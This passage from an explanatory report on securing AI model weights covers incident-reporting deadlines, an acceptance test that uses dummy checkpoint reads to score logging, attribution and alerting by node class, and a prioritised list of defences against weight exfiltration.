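The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses stolen weights more directly, listing the exfiltration of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches. Companies that sign it must submit an initial report within five days of becoming aware of such a breach.

These deadlines depend on what the company knows. If it cannot determine whether the intruder read the weights, a period that begins with "discovery" may never start. The company with cluster A, which had no file-access logs, could investigate for months without discovering a reportable incident, while the better-monitored company would know within days. A "reasonable belief" standard reduces this advantage of poor logging, because root access to a node with the weights, followed by a large outbound transfer, might be enough to support such a belief.

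A company can avoid the problem by setting its own deadline. For example, it could decide to treat a case as suspected access if it is still undetermined 72 hours after the company confirms that an intruder controlled a node with access to valuable weights. Its lawyers would then use a list of the records still missing to decide whom to notify.

### An acceptance test

An acceptance test extends the dummy-file check to the whole process, from the read to an analyst's response. Authorised staff make planned reads from every class of node that can reach the weights, and somebody outside the security team scores the results. The staff read a dummy checkpoint with the same permissions, logging rules and number of files as a real one, so they don't have to handle the actual weights.

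The organiser picks nodes at random and varies the method, using batch jobs, notebooks, direct logins and local copies. Analysts know that tests take place, but not when. Most of the test reads should be missing from the list of approved jobs, so that they should trigger an alert. A few should be on the list, to check that the system records approved loads without raising false alarms.

The organiser scores each unapproved read on whether it was recorded, attributed and alerted. A read counts as recorded if the central log has the correct file, node and time, and as attributed if an analyst can name the person from the logs alone. It counts as alerted if an analyst receives an alert and treats it as a possible theft. The analyst's response is included because OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June 2026 that staff misjudged. The organiser also measures the time from the read to the analyst's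 decision.

The invented company might get these results:

| Class of node | Reads | Recorded | Attributed | Alerted | Median time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 6 minutes |
| Evaluation | 20 | 20 | 17 | 15 | 25 minutes |
| Research training | 20 | 19 | 12 | 9 | 50 minutes |
| Login and data transfer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 10 minutes |
| Rented | 20 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 5 hours |

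The logs recorded 90 of the 100 reads, but nine of the ten misses were on rented nodes. A thief could choose those nodes, so the company should report results for each class of node separately. The sensors on the research nodes work, but shared accounts probably prevent analysts from identifying who made a read, and the alert rules miss more than half the reads.

If a system records all 20 reads in a 20-read test, this shows with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 14%, or one read in seven. A system that missed 14% of reads would still record all 20 about 5% of the time, because 0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05. For *n* successes and no failures, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A single miss in 20 raises the limit to about 22%.

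The last column below applies this limit to an investigation that finds no record of a read, assuming that the chance of access was 30% before anyone checked the logs.

| Test reads, all recorded | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence | Chance of access after an empty log |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 5.6% |
| 59 | 5% | 2.1% |
| 126 | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.4% |

A company needs 23 perfect trials to rule out access at the 5% level, so 20 would fall just short. It needs 126 for the 1% level. A script can make most of these test reads, and staff need to check attribution and alerts on only some of them.

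These figures assume that the trials are independent. Twenty reads on one node mostly test the same settings 20 times, so the company should spread the reads over different nodes, images and weeks, and repeat some after each update. The result also applies only to sensors that are running normally. An intruder with root may stop the agent, so the company should run a separate trial in which it stops the agent on an idle node and measures how long the central service takes to raise an alert.

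How fast an alert has to be depends on how quickly a thief could copy the weights out. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief may copy only four bits of each weight. That reduces a trillion-parameter model from 2 TB to 500 GB, which takes less than seven minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second. At that speed, the median decision on the company's serving nodes would come just in time, but the median decision on its research nodes would come far too late. If the company limited outbound traffic to 100 megabits a second, the same transfer would take 11 hours, and every class of node except the rented ones would have a comfortable margin. The rented nodes' median of five hours would also be fast enough if the limit covered them.

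### What to improve first

RAND's experts agreed more on which measures to include than on which matter most, so any ranking is partly a judgement. For a company that has a limited budget and keeps its weights in an object store, a sensible order is:

1. Turn on read logging for every store that holds valuable weights, and keep the records for at least a year in an account that the cluster's administrators can't edit. This costs little and also covers reads from nodes without a sensor.
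2. Reduce the number of copies, accounts and nodes that can reach the best model. RAND considers centralising the copies a prerequisite for many other controls. It also reduces the number of sensors the company needs.
3. Replace shared accounts and link each job to a person. Without this, the first improvement may identify only a service account.
4. Repair the agents on nodes that can read the weights and make them record file opens, starting with the class that did worst in the acceptance test.
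5. Record outbound traffic for each node and limit it where the work allows.
6. Add sensors outside the operating system and tamper-evident logs.

The order changes if the weights are on a parallel file system that every node mounts. An intruder with root on one node may be able to impersonate other users on that file system, so the company should separate the storage first, then repair the node sensors, then work on accounts. Sensor repairs should also come earlier if serving nodes keep local copies of the weights, because the central storage log doesn't cover those copies. On rented nodes, the first step may be a contract that gives the company access to the provider's records.

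Priorities also depend on the likely attacker. If the company worries mostly about its own staff, individual accounts and restricted interfaces should come before more node sensors, since an insider reading the weights may look like normal activity. Against a capable state, limits on outbound traffic should move to second place, because they still work when an intruder avoids detection. Some of RAND's experts considered these limits extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A company can settle this for its own cluster by measuring how much outbound traffic each class of node needs.

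The value of the model should determine how far down the list the company goes. An experimental model that the company could retrain in a day may need only the first step. All six are easy to justify for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or that could help someone cause serious harm. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can move the sensors and analysts protecting them to models that are still private.
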